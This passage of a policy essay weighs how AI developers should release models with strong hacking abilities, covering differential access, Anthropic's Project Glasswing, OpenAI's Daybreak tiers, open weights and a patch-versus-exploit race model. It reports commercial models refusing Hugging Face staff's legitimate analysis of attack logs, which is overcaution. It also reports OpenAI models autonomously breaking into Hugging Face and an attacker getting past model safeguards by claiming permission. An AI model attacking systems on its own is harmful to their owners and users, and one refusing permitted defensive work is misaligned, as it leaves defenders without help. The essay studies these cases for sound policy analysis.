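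Toner's point about costs also limits how much an expected defense can matter. In the earlier example, a released model causes 1 unit of harm a month until a defense arrives at month 6, and 0.2 units a month after that. Suppose attackers would get an equally capable model elsewhere at month 12. Releasing on day one then adds 7.2 units of harm, while waiting for the defense and releasing at month 6 adds 1.2. If attackers would get the equivalent at month 4, releasing on day one adds 4 units whether or not the defense comes. The expected defense strengthens the case for release only if it will arrive before the capability spreads by other routes. In that case, a delay may prevent most of the harm, but it also means six months without the model's benefits.

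Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the calculation itself. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe are mostly personal judgment, because forecasters have neither a good set of past cases nor a precise model to derive them from. Estimates of p for a particular patch are better supported, since software makers have long records of how quickly customers install updates. Estimates of p for a broad promise that society will adapt are about as poorly supported as the catastrophe estimates they criticize.

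If a release threshold can loosen when society's defenses improve, it should also tighten when they weaken. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the resulting risks. If this makes power or water systems easier to attack, a model that was acceptable last year may no longer be acceptable, even if the model itself is the same. Budget cuts can also weaken defenses. Developers have a commercial reason to notice improvements in defenses and much less reason to notice declines, so in practice the threshold might only loosen.

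A moving threshold also gives up some of the safety that better defenses create. With a fixed threshold, better defenses lower the risk from the models it permits. If developers respond to every improvement by releasing something more dangerous, total risk may stay near the limit. *Beyond the Binary (2026)*, which is about open-weight models, recommends that preparation reinforce efforts to govern AI at the source and never replace them. That advice is hard to reconcile with giving any credit for better defenses, though a developer could partly follow it by loosening a threshold less than the defenses have improved.

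Counting society's adaptation would also require measuring its defenses. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)* offers a way to structure assessments of a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. Even with good national assessments, a threshold suited to the best-defended country would leave others exposed, because developers often release one model to many countries at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", with little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks.

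### Whether anyone will use the buffer

A year-long buffer between a capability's appearance and its spread is very valuable, but only if hospitals and utilities use it to fix their systems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated security work, illustrates the same point with a chart that isn't based on measured data. In the chart, the capability of frontier models and of widely available ones rises steadily, while defensive capability stays flat until organizations put continuous defense in place.

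There are good reasons to expect society to waste the time. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favor resilience, explain in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the US government has done little about it because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not good at. Restrictions on a few AI companies look easier because the president can impose them alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* lists better resilience among its goals, but three months later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called it the most neglected part of AI safety.

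Toner's best reply is that restriction has the same problem, but worse. If nobody prepares, a restriction only postpones the attacks until it fails. Preparation also does not require a single agreement among governments, since a state agency, a software company or a hospital can start on its own. Some organizations have prepared early, including the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to get good at finding vulnerabilities.

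In 2026, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged organizations to use the "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common, and set out separate tasks for companies, governments and AI developers. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to helping essential services protect themselves, partly through subsidized access to OpenAI's own products. That figure measures planned spending, not how many water systems are now harder to attack.

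The objection therefore defeats automatic credit, in which a developer assumes that defenses will improve simply because there is time. It is much weaker against credit for specific work that is already funded and under way. The open letter sets no dates, but it suggests measuring progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work. A developer that wanted credit for the buffer could be asked for those measurements.

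## The view that defenders should get the model first

A developer that counts only finished defenses may be unable to release a model if defenders need the model to finish those defenses. One solution is to give defenders the model early, so they can build the defenses while most attackers lack access. The developer still gives no credit for promised defenses, and it judges the wider release against whatever defenders have built by then.

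In the earlier example, a released model causes 1 unit of harm a month, or 0.2 once a promised defense is in place. Suppose defenders need the model to build the defense and take six months, during which attackers cause 5 percent of the usual harm through leaks and stolen accounts. The restricted period then causes 0.3 units of harm and the next 18 months of public release cause 3.6, for a total of 3.9. Releasing to everyone on the first day causes 9.6 units, even if the defense arrives on time.

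The result depends heavily on what the developer does if the defense is late. If the developer releases at month 6 anyway and the defense never comes, the total is 18.3 units. A head start with a fixed end date therefore relies on the defense arriving in time, much like ordinary credit for future hardening. The developer can avoid that risk by ending the head start only when the defense is in place, but competitors can catch up during a long wait.

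### Differential access

The general strategy, called differential access, is to shape who may use a model, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. How tightly a developer restricts access depends first on what the model can do. If its hacking abilities are modest, the developer can let anyone use it and concentrate on getting defenders to adopt it, for instance by subsidizing security start-ups.

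For a more capable model, the developer can set up tiers of access. A company that makes an operating system might get the model with almost no safeguards. A smaller security firm might be able to use it to show that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version.

Only a handful of defenders would get the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a national intelligence agency. A developer or government could even keep such a model to itself and use it to run test attacks for others. A power company, for example, would then learn its weaknesses without having access to the model.

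The developer also has to choose which defenders get early access. It can ask how much damage would follow if attackers broke into an organization's systems, and whether the organization could use the model well and keep it secure. A major browser maker meets both criteria. A water utility is just as important to the people it serves, but it may have nobody who can run the model or protect the account, so it would probably gain more from a security company's product built on the model. The model's skills should also suit the user's job. A model that finds new software flaws is more useful to software makers, who can fix their own code, than to a hospital's incident team, which mostly can't fix the flaws.

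Differential access has several limits:

- Vetting users takes time, and fine control over what each user can do may require technical methods that developers don't have yet.
- Many defensive tasks are also offensive ones. A program that tests a network by breaking into it works equally well for a criminal.
- Restrictions can widen the gap between rich organizations and the schools, clinics and utilities that attackers already target.
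- A hostile state can build or steal an equivalent model. If it does so while most defenders are locked out, they will be less prepared than if they had been using such models all along.

A model's capability level helps a developer decide how tightly to restrict it at first, but not when to loosen the restrictions. A developer could admit more users as defenders fix existing flaws, which would give credit for hardening only once it is done. Anthropic gave a different reason for ending its restrictions in 2026.

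### Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The organizations would use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

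Anthropic offered participants credits worth up to $100 million for using the model, and pledged another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. An even split among the first 50 or so organizations would have given each about $2 million in credits. For these organizations, the credits partly answer Withers's worry that defenders cannot afford to run the best models across all their systems. But credits pay only for the model's work, and fixing a flaw also takes people. Anthropic seems to have recognized this. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, describes the company's plan to shift its support from finding flaws toward reporting and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

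The program changed quickly over the next month:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Anthropic launched Glasswing with Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic expanded the program | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners | The public, with safeguards; partners, without the cybersecurity safeguards |
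| June 12 | A US government order led Anthropic to suspend both new models | Nobody, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the order did not cover other Anthropic models |
| Late June | The government cleared Mythos 5 for some partners | Selected partners |
| By July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | The public again |

Fable 5 was the first model of Mythos Preview's class available to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms its June 9 release. The restricted period, counted from April 7, therefore lasted 63 days. Public access lasted three days before the suspension, so counting until Fable 5's return gives 85 days instead.

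Either number can be misleading, because the public did not get the model's full hacking abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic says Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check for requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including from business customers, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

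Glasswing partners kept their advantage in cybersecurity after June 9. A security engineer or attacker outside the program who asked Fable 5 to hunt for flaws would generally have got help from Opus 4.8 instead.

### Unfinished safeguards and unfinished hardening

A developer may hold a model back until its own safeguards are ready, because without them attackers could ask the model for help. It may also be waiting for defenders to harden their systems, because too many targets are still easy to attack. A developer can have both reasons, but they can lead to very different release dates.

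In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic said it had not released such a model because nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It planned a general release once it had those safeguards. It ran Glasswing because hardening was unfinished and another company might release a similar model without good safeguards. But Anthropic did not make its own release conditional on defenders fixing a certain share of the flaws first. On the day of the update, only about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws it had reported had a patch.

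The 63 days therefore don't show how long hardening takes. The release also depended little on credit for future hardening, because if the safeguards work, the public version gives attackers little extra help whether or not anyone has patched anything. A developer could take this route even if it counted only existing defenses.

Still, hardening matters as a backup if someone gets past the safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But AISI made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it expected someone to find one eventually. If that happens in month 4, the harm depends on the defenses in place by then. Anthropic planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive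 and to catch them quickly through monitoring.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards that a general release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later and called the safeguards robust enough. The change may have been less abrupt than it looks, because Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and it later described thousands of hours of testing in the weeks before launch by its own teams, the US government, AISI and private firms. But the timing shows how hard it was for outsiders to tell when the stated condition for release would be met. Safeguards are easier to test than a promise of future patches, but the developer still decides what test results are good enough.

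Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two new models. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. It believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Late that month, according to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The wider restrictions ended within days, and Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

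Defenders briefly lost the upgraded model because of doubts about the public version's safeguards. A program that depends on one company's servers can stop suddenly, and partners outside the United States are especially exposed to US government decisions. Governments can also prompt restricted releases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request.

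### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI responded to Mythos Preview about a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, OpenAI presented the release as broader access for verified defenders, in contrast to a tool for a small group of major companies. In May, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its main program for defenders (The Hacker News, 2026).

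In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives most defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that block many security requests, so that they can review code, study malware or investigate a break-in. Daybreak Red offers models with special training in cybersecurity to people whose authorized work includes attacking systems to test them.

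The tiers differ more than this suggests. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent of them with the ordinary filters and 2.0 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0 percent. Removing the outer filters made little difference because the general model still refused nearly all of these requests. Blue users can do a lot of ordinary defensive work, but someone who needs to build a working attack has to qualify for Red.

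Both tiers accept individuals as well as organizations. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, restricts what they may do, and requires legal attestations. From September 1, individual users also had to secure their accounts with hardware keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. These measures make misuse easier to trace and riskier for the person doing it, but they cannot guarantee that approved users will test only systems they have permission to test.

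OpenAI also works through security companies to reach organizations that could not run such a model themselves. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) dates this partner program to June. By August it included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model while its customers get the results. Depending on the job, the partner may have to limit what is tested, keep logs and have a person supervise. This resembles the arrangement in which a power company receives a test attack but not the model. OpenAI's later $1 billion commitment also covers training and technical support, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that US operators of essential services come first.

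By early September, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra to the public, even though OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its safety report that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own policy. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public did not get all of those abilities. OpenAI's arrangement was thus much like Anthropic's, with a powerful model for everyone and its most dangerous skills reserved for approved users.

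OpenAI added another step to its release process with GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model went first to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks. Caution was clearly warranted because researchers had used the model to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use such an attack to take full control of it. By then, Google had begun a similar program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

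### Whether the programs favor large firms

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's richest technology companies. They already had large security teams, while a county hospital with one technician had to wait. Some partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over rivals that Anthropic had not invited.

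The best reply is that these companies make the software everyone else runs. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux use the model to fix a flaw, a hospital that runs their software benefits without using the model itself. For most of the organizations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, giving a place in the program to a large software maker does far more good than giving it to a single hospital.

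The reply works for flaws in shared software if the hospital installs the patches. It mostly doesn't apply to problems specific to one organization, such as a badly configured network or a control system whose maker has gone out of business. Anthropic's June expansion partly filled this gap by adding organizations in power, water and healthcare, though many of the new members were again suppliers of widely used software. Even then, the program had only about 200 members, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

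OpenAI's open applications and partner program reach further, but the company still has a conflict of interest because it decides who counts as a trusted defender while also looking for customers. Shao describes cybersecurity as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses, so OpenAI has a reason to admit large buyers and perhaps to keep some abilities exclusive for longer than safety requires. It would help to publish the criteria, allow appeals, and let someone other than the developer choose some of the participants. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in June, when it announced plans for a program that cybersecurity organizations could apply to.

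### Whether restricted access can stay restricted

Each organization that gets early access adds another way for outsiders to get it too. An employee might misuse an account, or a criminal might steal one. Suppose, for illustration, that each organization has a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39 percent with 50 organizations and about 87 percent with 200.

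By the time OpenAI launched Daybreak, at least a few unauthorized parties had already gained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions, according to a reposted Verge article. A developer planning a head start should therefore allow for some attackers getting access, which is why the example at the start of this section assumed 5 percent of the usual harm.

Some leaks, however, do much less damage than others. Glasswing and Daybreak are closed deployments, in which people use the model through a service that the developer can monitor and shut off. Someone with a stolen account does not get the model itself, but can do harm until the developer notices. Logs, hardware keys and limits on use can shorten that time. Stealing the model's parameters would be much worse, because the thief could run the model indefinitely with no one monitoring its use.

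Insiders can also leak what the model has found. A partner may hold a list of serious unpatched flaws, and an attacker who obtained the list would not need the model to find them. Closing the partner's account would not help then, and the danger would last until users had installed the fixes.

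## The view that wide access strengthens defense faster

People who favor wide access worry mostly about the many defenders that a program like Glasswing excludes. These defenders may, within months, face attackers who have similar models, and a restricted release gives them little besides other people's patches to prepare with.

### Defenders outside the program

OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to give access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, later told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the company should not be the only judge of who gets access.

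The volunteers who maintain open-source software are probably the clearest case of defenders who lack tools. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes advanced security tools as a luxury that only large organizations could afford, even though most critical infrastructure depends on the volunteers' code. The foundation is a Glasswing partner, so an organization can believe that wide access strengthens defense faster and still take part in a restricted program. In August, according to Bitcoin Magazine, more than 70 digital-asset organizations complained that restrictions force legitimate researchers to use weaker models. They asked for clear trusted-access programs rather than public release.

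Safeguards can also block the work of defenders who do have access. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers were two OpenAI models acting autonomously. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff asked commercial models to analyze the attack logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

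Bianco (2026) calls the time defenders lose to such refusals "the safety penalty". Attackers avoid it by picking a model that doesn't refuse. But the incident is better evidence against poorly targeted safeguards than against vetting users. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and an account already approved for security work might not have been refused.

### More defenders than attackers

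Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes the broadest case for access. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from better models. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, as companies find when they hire people to test their defenses, so he expects a better model to add little to what these attackers can do.

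Defenders have never had enough staff. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, hopes every human security engineer will have a hundred AI agents that find flaws and eventually fix them on their own. Someone still has to work out how to make these agents reliable, and he expects the ideas to come from junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students as well as large companies. Academics similarly did the early work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it breaks.

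The weak point in this argument is that it is mainly about skilled attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled one, a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his résumé, which included his full name, on the server he was attacking from. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

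The case also counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will mostly avoid closed models because developers monitor them. Uren still agrees with Saxe about policy. He thinks the same hacker could now do as well with an open-weight model, so governments should focus on improving security.

Saxe's other evidence was that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks by mid-2026. That became harder to rely on in October, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He largely stands by it but is "nervous". The disclosures show how quickly a quiet period can end, but they don't refute Saxe, since many came from people trying to fix software and a disclosed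 flaw is not yet an attack.

### Whether many users find and fix more

Open-source advocates add that a large and varied group will notice flaws that a few partners miss. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. Open software lets many people share this work, while one company has to do all of it for closed software and nobody else can step in if that company is slow. Keeping code secret also protects it less than before, because AI can increasingly help attackers reconstruct how a program works from the finished product. Old device software is especially exposed, since much of it is closed and nobody maintains it anymore.

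Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, offers some support for the claim about finding flaws. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he says that during 2025 unremarkable young bug hunters suddenly began finding very complicated flaws, often in code that specialists had studied for 10 to 20 years. He attributes the change to publicly available models. This is one expert's impression. He also says that people with a little security knowledge now use the same models to write working attacks.

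Access can also help defenders fix flaws. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws and proposing fixes, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. A related program offering free scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. The figures are the company's own, and they don't show how many of those flaws a smaller group would have fixed anyway.

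But finding spreads more easily than fixing, because a project's maintainers still have to review each change. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate the cost of an accepted fix roughly as follows:

cost per fix = (generating + validating + packaging + reviewing) ÷ (reports × share that are genuine)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model generates 1,000 reports for $20,000 and 200 of them are genuine. Validating all the reports costs $100,000. Preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for each genuine one, and reviewing them, costs another $180,000. Each fix then costs $1,500. If generating the reports were free, each fix would still cost $1,400. If generation still cost $20,000 but inexperienced users sent in worse reports and only 50 were genuine, each fix would cost $3,300, even with fewer patches to prepare and review.

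GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a surge of low-quality automated reports that is already burning out maintainers. But if maintainers can use AI to cut the cost of validating reports by 90 percent, each fix in the first case costs $1,050. Wide access therefore helps most when it reaches the people who fix flaws, and giving it only to people who look for flaws could make things worse.

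### From managing access to promoting it

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept much of the case for a head start. They say they coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report, which proposed a small coalition, much like Glasswing, of developers and major software makers. They still think restricted access gives defenders valuable time, because AI finds flaws faster than people can safely patch them.

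They also list the drawbacks of restricted access. It can delay useful innovations, it makes developers' claims harder for outsiders to check, and it divides organizations into those that have the best models and those that don't. They mainly object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organizations that most need protection. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many older people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

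Their alternative resembles Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, and has three parts:

- **Triage** means deciding whom to help first. They would start with services such as water, energy and communications, and with software that many sectors share.
- **Translation** means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular setting. National laboratories could build digital copies of a water plant's control system, so that developers could test tools without endangering the real plant.
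- **Distribution** means getting the tools into use, for example by sending engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities.

Governments would have to pay for much of this, because security companies have little incentive to build products for small, poorly funded customers. Those customers used to be fairly safe because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap automated attacks could change that.

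The proposal addresses the problem of small organizations more directly than opening a model to the public would. A hospital with no security staff gains little from an account it cannot use, and thorough searches are expensive. Stamos says Palo Alto Networks spent about $1 million having Mythos search its code. But the plan may be slow. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months, while training skilled staff could take years, so their plan would have to begin with products that existing security companies can deliver quickly.

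### Hardening as a product of release

Few of these writers discuss thresholds directly, but their argument implies that a developer should compare a future with wide access to one without it, and estimate the defenses in each. If defenders harden their systems by using the model, future defenses depend partly on who has access to it. A developer that assumes defenses will stay at their release-day level therefore counts the help a release gives attackers but not the help it gives defenders.

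In the earlier example, attackers with the model cause 1 unit of harm a month, or 0.2 once a defense is in place. Now suppose small organizations need six months with the model to build that defense, and attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere at month 8. Before month 8, restricting access reduces harm to 5 percent of what it would otherwise be, and releasing the model publicly with safeguards reduces it to 20 percent. Small organizations without earlier access start building the defense at month 8. The table gives total harm over 24 months.

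| Release | Small organizations start as soon as they have access | Small organizations start at month 8 regardless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted to selected partners | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Public, with safeguards | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Public, without safeguards | 9.6 | 16 |

Restricted access delays the six-month period of danger without shortening it, because small organizations can't start preparing until attackers also have the model. Public access with safeguards works much better than restriction if these organizations start preparing immediately, but worse if they wait. The case for release therefore depends on defenders using their access quickly. Even when access is equal, attackers can have the advantage if they act sooner.

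The example understates the benefit of restricted access, because selected partners can fix software that everyone uses. If their fixes halved the harm during the six dangerous months, the restricted total would fall to 5.4, and wide access would lose most of its advantage.

### Whether delay compounds exposure

David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, argues in a white paper that waiting is itself risky. As SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarizes his argument, attackers keep improving while cautious institutions study the technology. Those institutions also lose influence over the standards others are writing, and they fail to build expertise, since people learn to supervise AI and catch its mistakes by using it.

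Mussington is addressing institutions that choose to wait, but restricted access also delays institutions that want to start. He recommends fast adoption with auditable records for outsiders and human control over important decisions, so he isn't arguing for release without precautions.

The harm from delay compounds only if starting late also makes the later work slower or harder. That seems plausible for a hospital that has to learn a new tool while under attack. If its defense then takes nine months instead of six, the restricted total in the example rises from 8.4 to 10.8. But late starters can also benefit from other people's experience. If they can buy a finished product and install it in four months, the total falls to 6.8. SC Media's summary gives no measurements to show which effect is larger.

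### Defenses that need more than the model

Saxe wants defenders to use AI to fix old weaknesses such as exposed administrator pages, missing two-step logins and outdated software. Organizations could have fixed many of these without AI, but they often lacked the staff or money, or could not interrupt a service to make the change. AI agents may do some of the work, but a hospital would still need money to replace an old scanner.

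The argument for wide access is weaker still in biology. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) claims that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access might just as easily help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* goes further, saying that attackers generally have the advantage. A model can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. It would be a serious mistake for a developer to give the same credit for wide access in biology as in software.

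### Wide access without open weights

Much of this case supports subsidized access to closed models with safeguards more than open-weight release. Saxe wants capable closed models to be widely available with monitoring. He defends open weights largely out of a separate fear that companies will otherwise run Chinese models on important systems.

Open weights offer defenders some advantages that a closed service cannot. Hugging Face kept stolen credentials and attack data on its own servers by running GLM-5.2 there. A local model also keeps working if a government suspends a commercial one, as happened with Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed Stamos's letter asking the government to reverse that suspension.

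These advantages matter, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. In the example, public release without safeguards does worse than restriction even when small organizations start at once. With a closed model, a developer can test the case for wide access by admitting more defenders in stages, checking whether they fix more, and cutting back access if misuse grows faster.

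## How long defenders need and how long they have

In the last set of examples, defenders needed six months with a model and attackers caught up at month eight. Those numbers were illustrative, but researchers have tried to estimate both.

The most detailed estimate of how long defenders need comes from a mathematical model. How long they have can be estimated from the time open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking, which several organizations have measured.

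### A race between patch and exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a release as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and picks a window, the number of rounds during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the model from everyone, which leaves both sides with the previous one. The defender and attacker then race over the same set of one to three software flaws, and each attempts one step per round.

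The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. From then on the attacker can strike every round. Each strike does 1 unit of damage times the share of users without the patch. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw faster.

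A round is seven days. Each step succeeds in any given round with a fixed probability that depends on which AI model the player has, so a step with probability κ takes 1/κ rounds on average. Shipping a tested patch always takes one round. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the average times for a single flaw are:

attacker ready = 1/0.31 (find) + 1/0.26 (build exploit) ≈ 7.1 rounds

defender ships = 1/0.31 (find) + 1/0.31 (write patch) + 1/0.37 (test) + 1 (ship) ≈ 10.2 rounds

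If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the attacker's time rises to 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds. The head start therefore moves defenders from an average of about three weeks behind the attacker to an average of about eleven days ahead.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's problem to having more steps. The same calculation for their older models suggests that this is only part of it:

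| Model on both sides | Attacker ready (rounds) | Defender ships (rounds) | Attacker's lead (rounds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | −4.6 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 3.1 |

With the two oldest models, the defender would have shipped first on average despite the extra steps. The attacker pulled ahead because newer models improved more at building exploits than at writing patches. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the success rate per round rose from 0.14 to 0.26 for exploits, but only from 0.24 to 0.31 for patches. If later models improve in the same way, defenders will need a head start more than they did in the past.

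Luck can also make a single race turn out very differently from the average. Suppose both sides work straight through their steps on one flaw at these rates. If both have Mythos Preview, the defender has about a 31 percent chance of shipping by the time the attacker is ready. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, that chance rises to about 55 percent, so the defender still loses nearly half the time.

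Winning the race also doesn't protect many people immediately. In the game, a patch reaches another 11 percent of users each week, so everyone has it after nine weeks. If a patch ships at round 10.2 and an attacker is ready at round 11.7, only about 17 percent of users have installed it by then. The process takes about 19 rounds, or 134 days, from the start of the search to the last installation.

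### The window a lab would choose

The lab in the game cares about defenders but also wants to sell its model. Its payoff is:

payoff = defender welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds withheld from attackers)

Defender welfare is the negative of the damage from attacks, minus a small penalty for each step the defender takes. Landolt and colleagues set the penalty for delay at 0.05 per round, so 20 weeks of delay count against the lab as much as one week of attacks on an unpatched flaw.

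With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it raises defender welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 for the entire 48-round game would raise welfare by 3.75. The second 24 weeks therefore add 0.27 in welfare but carry a delay penalty of 1.2, so the lab opens access after round 24.

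With one flaw, the best window is about half as long, with a median of 12 rounds, or 84 days. This makes sense because the defender can attempt only one step per round. Shipping one patch takes about 10 rounds on average and shipping two takes about 20, and the best window is a few rounds longer in both cases. At about 10 rounds per patch, fixing three flaws would take about 30 rounds, or seven months.

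Landolt and colleagues also compared early access with giving everyone better models. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the *Through the Looking-Glass* character who must keep running to stay in place. The result is some evidence against the hope that equal access favors defenders, but the game has only one defender and one attacker, so it cannot capture Saxe's point that defenders far outnumber attackers.

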